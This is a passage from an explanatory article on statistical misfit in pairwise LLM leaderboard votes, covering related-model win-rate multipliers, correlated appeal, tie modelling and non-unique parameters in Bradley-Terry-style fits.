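A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% chance of winning to 57%, and a 70% chance to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. The actual gap was 105 Arena points, and the implied gap was 73. Under Arena's own rule for ties, the multiplier for versions is only 1.19.

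An old idea from the theory of choice explains the pattern. Two very different answers each appeal to some voters and not to others, so even the weaker model often wins. Two similar answers share most of what people like or dislike about them, so the vote depends on the few details that differ, and the better answer wins more reliably. If the random part of each model's appeal has the same variance, and these random parts have correlation ρ for related models and zero for unrelated ones, then approximately

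k = 1/√(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The similarity of the answers supports this explanation. In the 2025 votes, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation increase in wording similarity, and once the fit included wording, knowing which models were related added little. In the older votes, family relationships still mattered after adjusting for wording and format.

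The effect also persisted in checks on vote timing and prompt topics. Still, the estimate for versions depends on only 17 pairs, and in the 2025 votes the three multipliers differ clearly from 1 only when tested together.

### Why the order hardly changes

Correcting for related models changed scores in the 2023–24 votes by 2.2 Arena points on average and by eight at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models changed order. The order changed little partly because a positive multiplier can widen or narrow a predicted gap but cannot reverse it, and partly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

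A correction based on similarity of wording and format had a larger effect on the 2025 votes, moving some models by up to 21 points. Most of these models gave answers unlike those of other models. A change of 21 points matters because only 34 points separate first and fifteenth place in the Text Arena.

On average, two unrelated models' results against shared opponents predict the odds between them. Bakshi and colleagues took pairs of models with at least three opponents in common and compared their direct results with the odds implied by those opponents. If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, a plot of direct against implied log-odds has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs and 1.28 for versions of the same model.

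Individual pairs can still depart from that average. In the 2023–24 data, the variance of the results was 1.71 times what chance alone would explain. Standard errors that assume the formula is exactly right would need to be about 30% larger to allow for this.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that allow three competitors to beat one another in a circle. These predicted votes left out of the fit almost no better than models that don't allow circles. So circles like the three-model example, where the schedule alone decided the order, do not seem to be a major feature of these votes, though the test does not rule out individual cases.

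The misfit matters most to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were, because adding more only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

### Ties and parameters without a unique value

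Ties are another source of misfit. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli and colleagues fitted two standard models that treat a tie as a separate outcome, including Davidson's, and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Both models use a single number for ties. Replacing it with a number for each pair, built from contributions by the two competitors, made the errors on ties about 100 times smaller.

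Extra parameters always improve the fit to recorded votes, so predicting new votes is a harder test. Bakshi and colleagues measured this by log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), which was about 1.05 per vote for the ordinary formula. Their correction reduced it by only 0.00096, and 0.00091 of that came from better predictions of ties. Treating ties well therefore improves the predicted probabilities slightly, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better order.

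Ameli and colleagues also let the random parts of two models' appeal vary together. The chance that i beats j then depends on

(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ)

where μ is a model's average score, σᵢᵢ is the variance of its random part and σᵢⱼ is the covariance between two models. This formula has no unique solution. Doubling every μ and multiplying every σ by four leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every σ. The researchers add constraints to select one solution.

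This non-uniqueness comes from how they wrote the model, not from missing battles, since they assume from the start that the comparison graph is connected. More votes would not remove it. Neither change alters the order of the average scores, though, so the choice of constraint does not affect the ranking. Missing battles between two groups, by contrast, leave the order undetermined.
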